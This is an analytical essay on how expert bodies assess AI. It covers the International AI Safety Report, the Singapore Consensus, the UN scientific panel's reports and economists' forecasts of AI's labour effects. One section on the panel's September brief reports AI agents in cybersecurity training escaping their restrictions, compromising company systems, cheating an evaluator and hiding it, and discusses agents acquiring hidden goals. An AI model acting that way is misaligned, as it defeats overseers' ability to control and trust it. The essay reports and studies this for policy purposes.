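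The two updates were meant to keep the report current between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards a month later. Both were produced under the same chair, so the team could publish them without waiting for governments to approve the wording. The IPCC's members, by contrast, have met six times without agreeing on a timetable.

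Because it focused on emerging risks, the 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. It added a section on human autonomy. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Those concerns are closer to the dropped sections than to the ones that were kept.

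### What the 2026 edition says about cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues are most confident about what AI systems can do. They write that the systems are "particularly good at discovering software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code". In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The summary at the head of the section omits the planting and mentions only vulnerabilities "in real software", so a minister who read only the summary would think the result a little more impressive than it was.

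The International AI Safety Report states almost as firmly that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

The experts are less confident about AI's effects. They judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that its contribution to the theft of data and passwords "appears to be limited". They do not know whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, partly because better detection also increases the number of attacks recorded. They also do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

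This last uncertainty leads to a tradeoff. A model that refuses all questions about hacking hinders criminals, but also the engineers who fix security flaws. The International AI Safety Report concludes that policymakers must "strike a careful balance" between encouraging defensive research and limiting the spread of offensive tools. The report makes no policy recommendations. This statement comes close to one, but it commits nobody to anything, since any government could agree with it.

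### What it says about jobs and autonomy

The labour chapter begins by reporting that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 per cent in emerging ones, are exposed to AI. "Exposed" means only that AI could do or help with tasks in those jobs, so these figures do not predict how many people will lose work.

The evidence on what has happened so far is mixed:

- In most workplace experiments, AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 per cent.
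- Studies covering Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment.
- On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release.
- Another study of freelance work found that demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

Economists disagree more about the future. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions about two factual questions: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

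The International AI Safety Report makes more tentative claims about jobs than about hacking, mainly because of what researchers can test rather than a clash of values. They can test a hacking system in a competition, but they have no comparable test for wages in 2035. The cyber chapter's claims are just as tentative when they concern the effects of hacking capabilities on society.

Values matter more in a finding about which tasks AI takes over. When AI automates the expert parts of a job, less skilled people can do the rest, so employment in that job grows but wages fall. When it automates the simpler parts, wages rise and employment falls. A young person looking for work might prefer the first outcome, and an experienced worker who expects to keep the job might prefer the second. Bengio and colleagues report both effects without ranking them, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch's mapmaker would.

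The International AI Safety Report also lists "pacing AI deployment" among the measures that researchers have proposed to give workers time to adapt. The finance and labour ministers in the earlier example faced this choice, but they would find no estimate here of how many careers a delay would save or how much output would be lost. The report describes the central challenge as supporting workers without stalling productivity growth. The writers' rules require them to stop before weighing these goals against each other, but on this question they also lack most of the numbers they would need to do so.

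The section on human autonomy involves value judgements from the start, in how it defines autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, and acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition for dealings between people and AI. They cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. People who accept the study could still dispute the judgement that this measured drop is a risk to autonomy rather than an ordinary drawback of relying on a good tool.

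### Who backed it

According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Nine of the countries were European: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile were the countries from the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were those from Africa. The rest were China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

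The United States declined to back the final version of the new edition, Bengio confirmed, although American officials had commented on drafts. It had a nominee on the panel for the interim version and the 2025 report, and still had one in July 2025. The government gave no public reason for declining. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have objected to international commitments in general rather than to anything in the text.

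A government's backing means less here than at the IPCC. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the countries listed have not approved any particular sentence. China's presence on the list doesn't show that Beijing accepts the passage on state-linked hackers, and Chinese officials could disown it more easily than an IPCC summary they had approved line by line. But the refusal of the United States, home to most leading AI companies, did not stop publication or remove any findings. At the IPCC in 2022, a quarrel between the United States and China was enough to remove a figure from the summary.

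### Scope, selection and influence

One objection to the scope is that ministers need to know AI's benefits as well as its risks to make decisions. The International AI Safety Report mentions benefits in medicine, education and research, but does not assess them as systematically as the harms. Bengio and colleagues reply that the governments at Bletchley asked for an account of risks, and that societies will realise AI's full potential only if they manage those risks. This is a fair defence of the mandate. Safety and benefit often go together, but they conflict when a safeguard delays a useful product. The report's chapter on loss of control acknowledges that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits.

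The choice of writers is open to question too. The chair chooses them, and could pack the team with ideological allies, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute feared governments would do with an AI panel. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and so has Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the report. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and dismisses such fears, did not contribute. Nearly all of the 33 writers' listed institutions are in Europe or North America.

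The list does include prominent sceptics. Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser; they wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. The senior advisers also include researchers from Brazil, Chile and China. This variety has some value, but outsiders can't easily check how much influence each person had, because the rules don't require the chair to publish reviewers' comments and the replies to them, which the IPCC does publish.

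There is more evidence that governments circulate the report than that they act on it. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) republished one of the interim updates and named the Australians who had contributed. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. None of this shows that a finding changed a law or a budget. But the report makes no recommendations, so its influence on later decisions is harder to trace, and the lack of evidence doesn't prove that officials ignored it.

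### Agreeing on what to study, and asking the same questions again

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a different kind of expert consensus, about research. It came out of a meeting on AI safety that Singapore hosted in May 2026, and was published in July. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, whereas AI companies only review drafts of the Safety Report.

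Rivals could agree, the contributors thought, because a shared research agenda helps everyone and does little or no harm to their competitive positions. They named four areas of work: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling those systems in use, and preparing society for failures. The last became a separate area in 2026, after a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The contributors reported that new models had raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. The Safety Report, published only five months earlier, had given a cautious account of AI and hacking.

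Setting priorities involves tradeoffs when money is short. Suppose a government has $10 million, enough for either trials of how chatbots affect mental health or tests that catch models hiding dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus recommends both but does not rank them. It gives more useful guidance on child sexual abuse material, saying that the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt existing tools. A government could infer that standards would do more good there than research grants.

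The contributors call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but also ask for "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers adopt good practice. They don't say who would impose these or what they would cost, which probably made the sentence easier for company employees to accept.

The Singapore Consensus is not independent confirmation of the Safety Report. Bengio sat on its steering committee, and two of its lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had worked on the Safety Report.

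Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) works much more slowly. After its 2021 report, the next came out in November 2026. A standing committee recruits a new panel of experts for each report, and governments have no formal part. The 2021 panel answered 12 standing questions, which the committee meant later panels to answer again. The questions cover AI's most promising opportunities and most pressing dangers. One is about how governments should act, a question the Safety Report's rules would bar its writers from answering.

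Asking the same questions in each report makes it harder for a panel to drop an awkward subject and lets readers see how expert opinion has changed. But AI changes a lot in the five years between reports. The 2021 AI100 report appeared 14 months before ChatGPT, and anyone who relied on AI100 alone had to wait until late 2026 for an update.

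## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Safety Report's chair decides the text when its contributors cannot agree, but the founding rules of the UN's panel give nobody that power. The rules require its 40 experts to write a report every year and let them decide how. Governments don't approve the wording, so the panel's first two publications give some idea of what a varied group of experts will agree to say without government delegates. The experts agreed on what AI systems can do and admitted that they could not say how this would affect employment. In several places they also told governments what was needed, although their mandate is to describe rather than prescribe.

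### A mandate without a procedure

The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The main ones are:

- Forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.
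- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. They can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary.
- They leave out military uses of AI.

The last rule is awkward to apply because a model that could help a terrorist make a virus could also help an army. The panel has concluded that its mandate covers the terrorist's use but not the army's.

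The resolution doesn't specify how members should choose topics, who should review their drafts, or what happens when they disagree. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments settles these questions. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, pointed out that the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs would have to both write the rules and administer them.

No government can delete a sentence from the panel's reports, but governments keep some influence over the panel. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records a briefing on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the first report came out. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, so governments acting together could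 rewrite the panel's mandate or let it lapse.

### How governments came to leave the gap

Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel's work.

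Each side's position suited its circumstances. A country with many AI researchers can expect its scientists and their published studies to shape any assessment, while a country with few has more to gain from a formal role for its government. For much the same reason, developing countries speak up more when the IPCC approves its summaries.

Both sides wanted to keep the panel independent of large technology companies. Governments also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money. But they could not agree on detailed principles, and Oweke says they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution passed by consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Governments had to choose between more political control and more scientific freedom, and they agreed on a text that left much of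 the choice to the experts. This fits the original argument that seeking consensus on a tradeoff leads to vagueness.

### The appointments and the American objection

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 19 women and 21 men. They come from 37 countries, including eight in Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other countries have one. By comparison, nearly all the Safety Report's writers work at institutions in Europe or North America.

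The consensus among governments did not last until the appointments. The General Assembly approved the 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. About 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not dictate AI governance, and that it should concentrate on its core work, such as peace and security, and stop trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

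The objection is wrong about the panel's powers, since the panel cannot regulate anything, but it makes more sense as a worry about where the panel's work might lead. The experts later wrote that they started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind. They also called a UN-based platform for talks between governments, AI developers and scientists "one promising option". That mild claim may well be right, but the United States disputes that the UN is the best place to govern AI, and research on AI cannot settle that dispute.

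The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, come from universities. They could join despite their government's vote because members serve in a personal capacity.

### What forty experts agreed on

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. In that time they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They had to finish before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

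Some mistakes in the report reflect the haste with which it was written. The executive summary states that "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, without naming a country, while the economics chapter gives roughly 60 per cent since 1940, for the United States only. The panel also describes a "1,000% surge" in the security flaws fixed each month in the Firefox browser, but its monthly figures, 20 to 30 in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, amount to a rise of at least 1,300 per cent. These mistakes don't undermine the main findings, but a line-by-line review would probably have caught them.

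The panel describes its text as "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). The disclaimer seems reasonable for 40 people with four months to write, but readers can learn very little from it about how many members support any particular sentence. Suppose the report contains 100 findings and each member rejects two. The disclaimer would be accurate if every rejection were of a different finding, so that 80 findings had one dissenter each. It would be equally accurate if half the members rejected the same two findings, which would then have only 20 supporters.

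The members were supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. They report some disputes in the literature, such as whether AI-generated content has already interfered with elections, but do not identify any question on which they themselves disagreed. They also have no equivalent of the IPCC's scales of confidence and likelihood.

### Confident about tests, unsure about jobs

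The panel's strongest findings concern what AI systems can do in tests, and its most tentative ones concern the economy.

| Subject | What the panel reports |
|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | The best models answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023 |
| FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning | 88% in 2026, up from 19% in January 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI can complete | Doubling every four to seven months, in one study |
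| American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Employment down by about 15%, relative to other workers |
| Danish workers | Almost no effect on employment, hours or wages |
| Productivity of whole economies | Science cannot yet say whether gains on single tasks will add up |
| Labour market overall | No clear conclusion about the shape of the effects |

All of these are factual questions. As in the Safety Report, the difference in confidence comes from what researchers can test, not from values. The panel notes that some companies publicly blame AI for layoffs that may have had other causes, which makes AI's effect on jobs harder to measure. It also warns that most studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal work, so their results may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Forecasts of the economic effects differ by at least a factor of ten.

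In one place the panel concludes more than its evidence allows. It treats the difference between the American and Danish results as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers young workers in the most exposed jobs, and the panel gives no figure for young Danes in similar jobs. The results may differ because the studies covered different people.

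The panel itself also describes weaknesses in the evidence behind its confidence about capabilities. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can recognise that they are being tested. Developers design much of the safety testing of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel criticises this kind of evidence and then relies on it without explaining how it corrects for the problem. They are right that readers need to know which figures come from developers. But the panel could hardly have left out all such evidence, because often nobody else has access to the systems.

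### From description to advice

The panel promises to be policy-relevant without being prescriptive. Most of the report keeps to this, but some sentences are prescriptive. The right-hand column below shows three of them rewritten as conditional findings; the findings are invented.

| What the panel wrote | The value judgement in it | A conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| "Good jobs" have "fair compensation, worker autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity" | These matter most in a job, ahead of, say, security or short hours | "Where firms retrained staff, pay rose but working hours became less predictable" |
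| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | The extra safety is worth its cost | "If companies were liable for harm, they would test more and release products later" |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | This problem should come before others | "Rules on how platforms rank posts would reach harms that rules on single posts miss" |

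The panel also writes that AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, are a step change that "demands action", and that getting the full benefits of AI while minimising its risks "requires good governance". Hardly anyone would disagree with the second statement, which may be why 40 people could accept it, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its money on inspectors or on retraining.

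The panel could reply that "needed" means needed for goals that governments have already accepted, such as human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Experts on the ozone treaty worked this way, taking the phase-out of CFCs as given. But the ozone goal was a single phase-out with a deadline, whereas there are many development goals and they can conflict. Goal 8 alone includes both economic growth and decent work. When a policy advances one but harms the other, the panel can't settle which should take priority by pointing to the goals.

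The experts came closer to their mandate when they compared ways of releasing AI models. If a company keeps a model private, outsiders have no control over it, and the company has the most power to prevent misuse, though still not enough. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can adapt the model to their own language or needs, but the company can then do almost nothing about misuse. The panel put these consequences side by side in a table and did not say which form of release governments should favour. The table maps the tradeoff in the way Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted, and people who disagree about open models could all use it.

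They were less neutral about children. They wrote that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults. Both points are factual and probably correct. But they didn't mention how a ban might help children, so a reader would think the evidence had ruled it out.

Even careful wording can become a recommendation when others repeat it. The panel wrote that shared financing, including a Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General, "may help" countries that cannot afford to develop AI alone. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* calls the fund "the Panel's proposed response". That overstates what the panel wrote, although this was the only fund it named.

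### The September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without anyone directing the individual steps. The panel published its first thematic brief about this incident on 21 September, within twelve weeks of its end. The brief used the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and earlier research.

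The web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the main findings, which are much more restrained about policy than the July report.

| Question | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Can greater capability help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do? | Yes |
| Does stopping this incident show that people will keep control of more capable agents? | No |
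| How likely is a severe loss of control? | No estimate |
| When might it happen? | No estimate |
| What should governments do? | No recommendations, but a review of methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power |

The narrower subject probably made it easier for the panel to refrain from making recommendations. In July it had to cover subjects from farming to democracy in fewer than 50 pages of text, and it often replaced a long argument with a phrase such as "is needed". In September it had only one incident to cover and could describe, for example, how other industries report accidents, leaving readers to decide whether to adopt the same practices.

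The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), uses stronger language. It gives two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that agents may acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them, and then hide what they do. The evidence may support both. Calling the second graver is a judgement about how bad each problem would be, and it affects which one a minister will remember. The release also claims that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling".

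The panel's main warning is that halting the incident gives no assurance about more capable systems, but this would be true after almost any accident. The stronger evidence is that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which suggests that the usual checks may work less well on such systems. The panel adds that it does not treat its uncertainty about severe loss of control as a sign that AI will stay controllable. But it does not give even a rough probability, so a minister cannot tell whether the experts think the danger is remote or likely.

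The speed also had a drawback. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. According to the brief's web page, later versions will appear at the same address with the earlier ones listed, so readers can see that the text has changed. For an incident this recent, publishing early and revising seems better than waiting for the next annual report. At the end of September, the panel's website listed no other briefs.

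### Who speaks for the panel?

On the day the brief came out, several members spoke at an event in New York. The news agency AFP asked about recent warnings from people who had left AI companies. One, Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". New Vision published AFP's account as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

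Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. He worried less about fear than about people shouting, because someone else can shout just as loudly.

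The members were speaking for themselves. They serve on the panel in a personal capacity, and AFP attributed each remark to the person who made it. The panel has not assessed whether frightening language helps, which is partly a question of values and partly one of psychology, but a headline about "UN AI experts" can easily make such remarks look like a panel finding. The panel's own press release that day, which expressed an "insidious and grave" concern, was not reassuring.

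Barral's employer has an obvious interest in calmer talk about AI, particularly since a research engineer who left the company in July had given warnings similar to Coxon's. That is a reason to treat the remark with some caution, but Ressa, who works for no AI company, made a similar point.

### The dispute over the definition

The panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" caused an argument about responsibility. Salvaggio thinks the definition hides the people who build the systems, and traces this omission through four definitions.

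| Definition | Objectives | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The comparison supports the criticism that people have gradually disappeared from official definitions, but the OECD began leaving them out before the panel existed. The lines after the panel's definition mention people only as the source of the texts and images that models learn from. Elsewhere the experts assign responsibility more directly, writing that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", because developers choose how to train and deploy the systems.

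Salvaggio suspects that Bengio's concern with existential risk influenced the definition, since its wording draws attention to what a system might do by itself and away from the company that made it. That is possible, but Bengio was one of 40 members, and outsiders have no record of who proposed the definition or who objected to it.

### Independence from whom?

The missing record is also one of the main complaints of Tucker and colleagues, who published their criticism a week after the report. They distinguish independence from states and independence from industry, and say that the panel has demonstrated neither. They want it to publish:

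- the threshold for a consensus and the treatment of minority views
- summaries of meetings and replies to expert comments
- each member's interests
- the amount each donor gave and any conditions.

The panel has fairly good safeguards against government influence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and both the FAQ and the September press release state that the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the UN is still involved in the panel's work. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says governments were unwilling to give that office the job alone. UN employees cannot be members, but nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the July report. According to UN Transcripts, the Secretary-General introduced that report alongside the co-chairs, even though its disclaimer says that it does not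 represent the UN's views. There is no evidence that officials changed a finding, but they were involved closely enough that publishing the drafts and comments would be worthwhile.

The panel has weaker safeguards against industry influence. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The nationality rule doesn't limit this, since Barral, for example, counts as a member from France. Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and creating separate advisory councils for companies and civil society. Governments adopted neither idea. The four are a small share of the panel's 40 members, but they could all work on the same chapter.

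The ozone treaty's technology panel had far more company employees than the UN panel and still produced good advice, but its organisers had chosen people with opposed interests. The four employees of large technology companies on the UN panel may work for competing firms, but those firms probably want much the same thing on questions such as liability. To provide a similar check, the UN panel would need members from the hospitals, banks or newspapers that are harmed when AI products fail.

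According to the FAQ, members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The resolution requires this when people apply and throughout their term, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues describe three existing models. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of the three because the panel itself warns about the concentration of power in AI.

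The other concern is the panel's funding. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, without saying how much each gave. On 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion but does not prove that donors influenced the panel. The brief published four days before the article did not treat OpenAI gently, but influence over which subjects the panel takes up would be harder to detect.

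Tucker and colleagues also think the July report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, reflecting the research interests of prominent members. This criticism is only partly fair. Five of the report's eight headline findings concern concentrated power, inequality, public information or human rights, and only one is mainly about agents that act on their own. The criticism is more justified for the environment, which gets one bullet point in a chapter mostly about security.

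The critics disclose their own connections. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can consider these connections when they weigh the criticism, but they cannot yet do the same for the panel's members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate a few months later. If the members have published how they settle disagreements by then, governments will be able to judge that process as well as the report.

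## Expert forecasts of AI's effects

The UN panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, and outsiders cannot tell whether its 40 members would have chosen similar numbers. An assessment body could instead use structured elicitation, in which organisers collect experts' probabilities by a fixed method and report their spread. It could publish every answer without requiring the experts to agree.

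### One median, two very different groups

The full method has five steps:

1. The organisers define an outcome precisely enough for someone to check later whether it happened.
2. Each expert privately gives a probability or, for a quantity such as economic growth, a low, middle and high estimate.
3. The experts exchange reasons.
4. They give their numbers again, privately.
5. The organisers publish the spread of answers, along with the reasons.

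Defining the outcome to be forecast is hard. In the spring of 2026 a panel of experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports that shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, though many readers would say that the predicted event had happened.

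The last step matters because a summary number can hide a split among experts. Suppose two groups of nine experts estimate the chance that AI will halve the number of junior programming jobs by 2035.

| Group | Answers (%) | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 | 20% | 19% to 21% |
| Split | 1, 2, 3, 5, 20, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 20% | 3% to 70% |

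A minister who heard only the median would get the same figure, 20 per cent, from both groups, even though only one expert in the split group believes anything close to that. If that expert left, the split group's median would rise to 32.5 per cent, while the united group's would stay at 20 per cent whichever member left.

Experts can also be unsure without disagreeing. If all nine say that between 10,000 and a million jobs could be lost, a minister gains nothing by asking which of them is right. Organisers therefore need a range from each expert as well as a best guess.

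### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used most of this method to study the American economy. They collected ranges and written reasons, but did not have participants discuss and then revise their forecasts. Their final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

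Participants gave the probability of three scenarios for 2030, which describe what AI can do, however many people use it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

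They then made an overall forecast for the economy, taking everything into account, and a separate forecast assuming each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecasts, overall and under rapid progress, for annual growth in 2045–2049 and labour force participation in 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, and it was 62.6 per cent in January 2025.

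| Group | Growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation would fall even without much progress in AI, because the population is ageing. Economists expect it to be 59.2 per cent in 2050 under the slow scenario, 4.2 points higher than under the rapid one. At today's population, that difference is about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues describe it as roughly 10 million lost jobs, but participation also falls when people choose to stop working, so the number alone isn't enough to judge how bad the change would be.

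The groups' medians are close enough to look like a consensus, but the economists' ranges are wide. When Karger and colleagues pooled every economist's forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the 10th and 90th percentiles were about 45 and 65 per cent.

The method of combining forecasts also affects how much disagreement the result shows. For growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the median of the economists' high estimates is 7.0 per cent. Pooling their full forecasts puts the 90th percentile at 8.4 per cent, because the pool retains the forecasts of economists who expect far more growth than their colleagues. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results because these may be more accurate. An assessment body that wants the most accurate single forecast may therefore choose a method that hides the dissent Beatty and Oppenheimer wanted people to see.

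### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

In 2025 Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they vary:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

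They then split each part again, into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed and the disagreement between economists.

| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
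| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from economists' own uncertainty. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about what capable AI would do to the economy. Many expect its effects to arrive slowly, as those of electricity and personal computers did, or expect shortages of energy and chips to hold AI back. A forecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says AI's capabilities grow faster than companies can deploy them, because companies have to deal with regulations city by city.

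The result depends on how much difference the economists think rapid progress would make. Suppose two of them expect growth of 3.3 per cent with rapid progress and 2.3 per cent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 5 per cent chance and the other 25 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 2.35 and 2.55 per cent, only 0.2 points apart, even though one thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the other does. If both thought rapid progress would add 20 points to growth, as some theorists of "explosive growth" consider possible, their forecasts would be 4 points apart. Cunningham could therefore still be right about a debate that includes those theorists.

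The calculation also understates disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. As a result, an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress may appear to disagree about economics when they actually disagree about AI progress. The median growth forecasts for 2030 in those two scenarios were 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, a large difference given that the middle half of economists' overall forecasts ran from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem, that people may have read the scenarios differently, but think it was small because the participants' written reasons suggested similar readings. The finding that economists disagree a good deal about AI's effects seems solid, but the ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 is probably too extreme.

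### Similar forecasts, different policies

In the same survey, 57.1 per cent of the public and 13.7 per cent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, although the two groups' overall forecasts of growth and participation differed only modestly. Economists expected the guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies surveyed. Yet 62.3 per cent of them supported more generous unemployment insurance, which they expected to have no effect on growth or participation.

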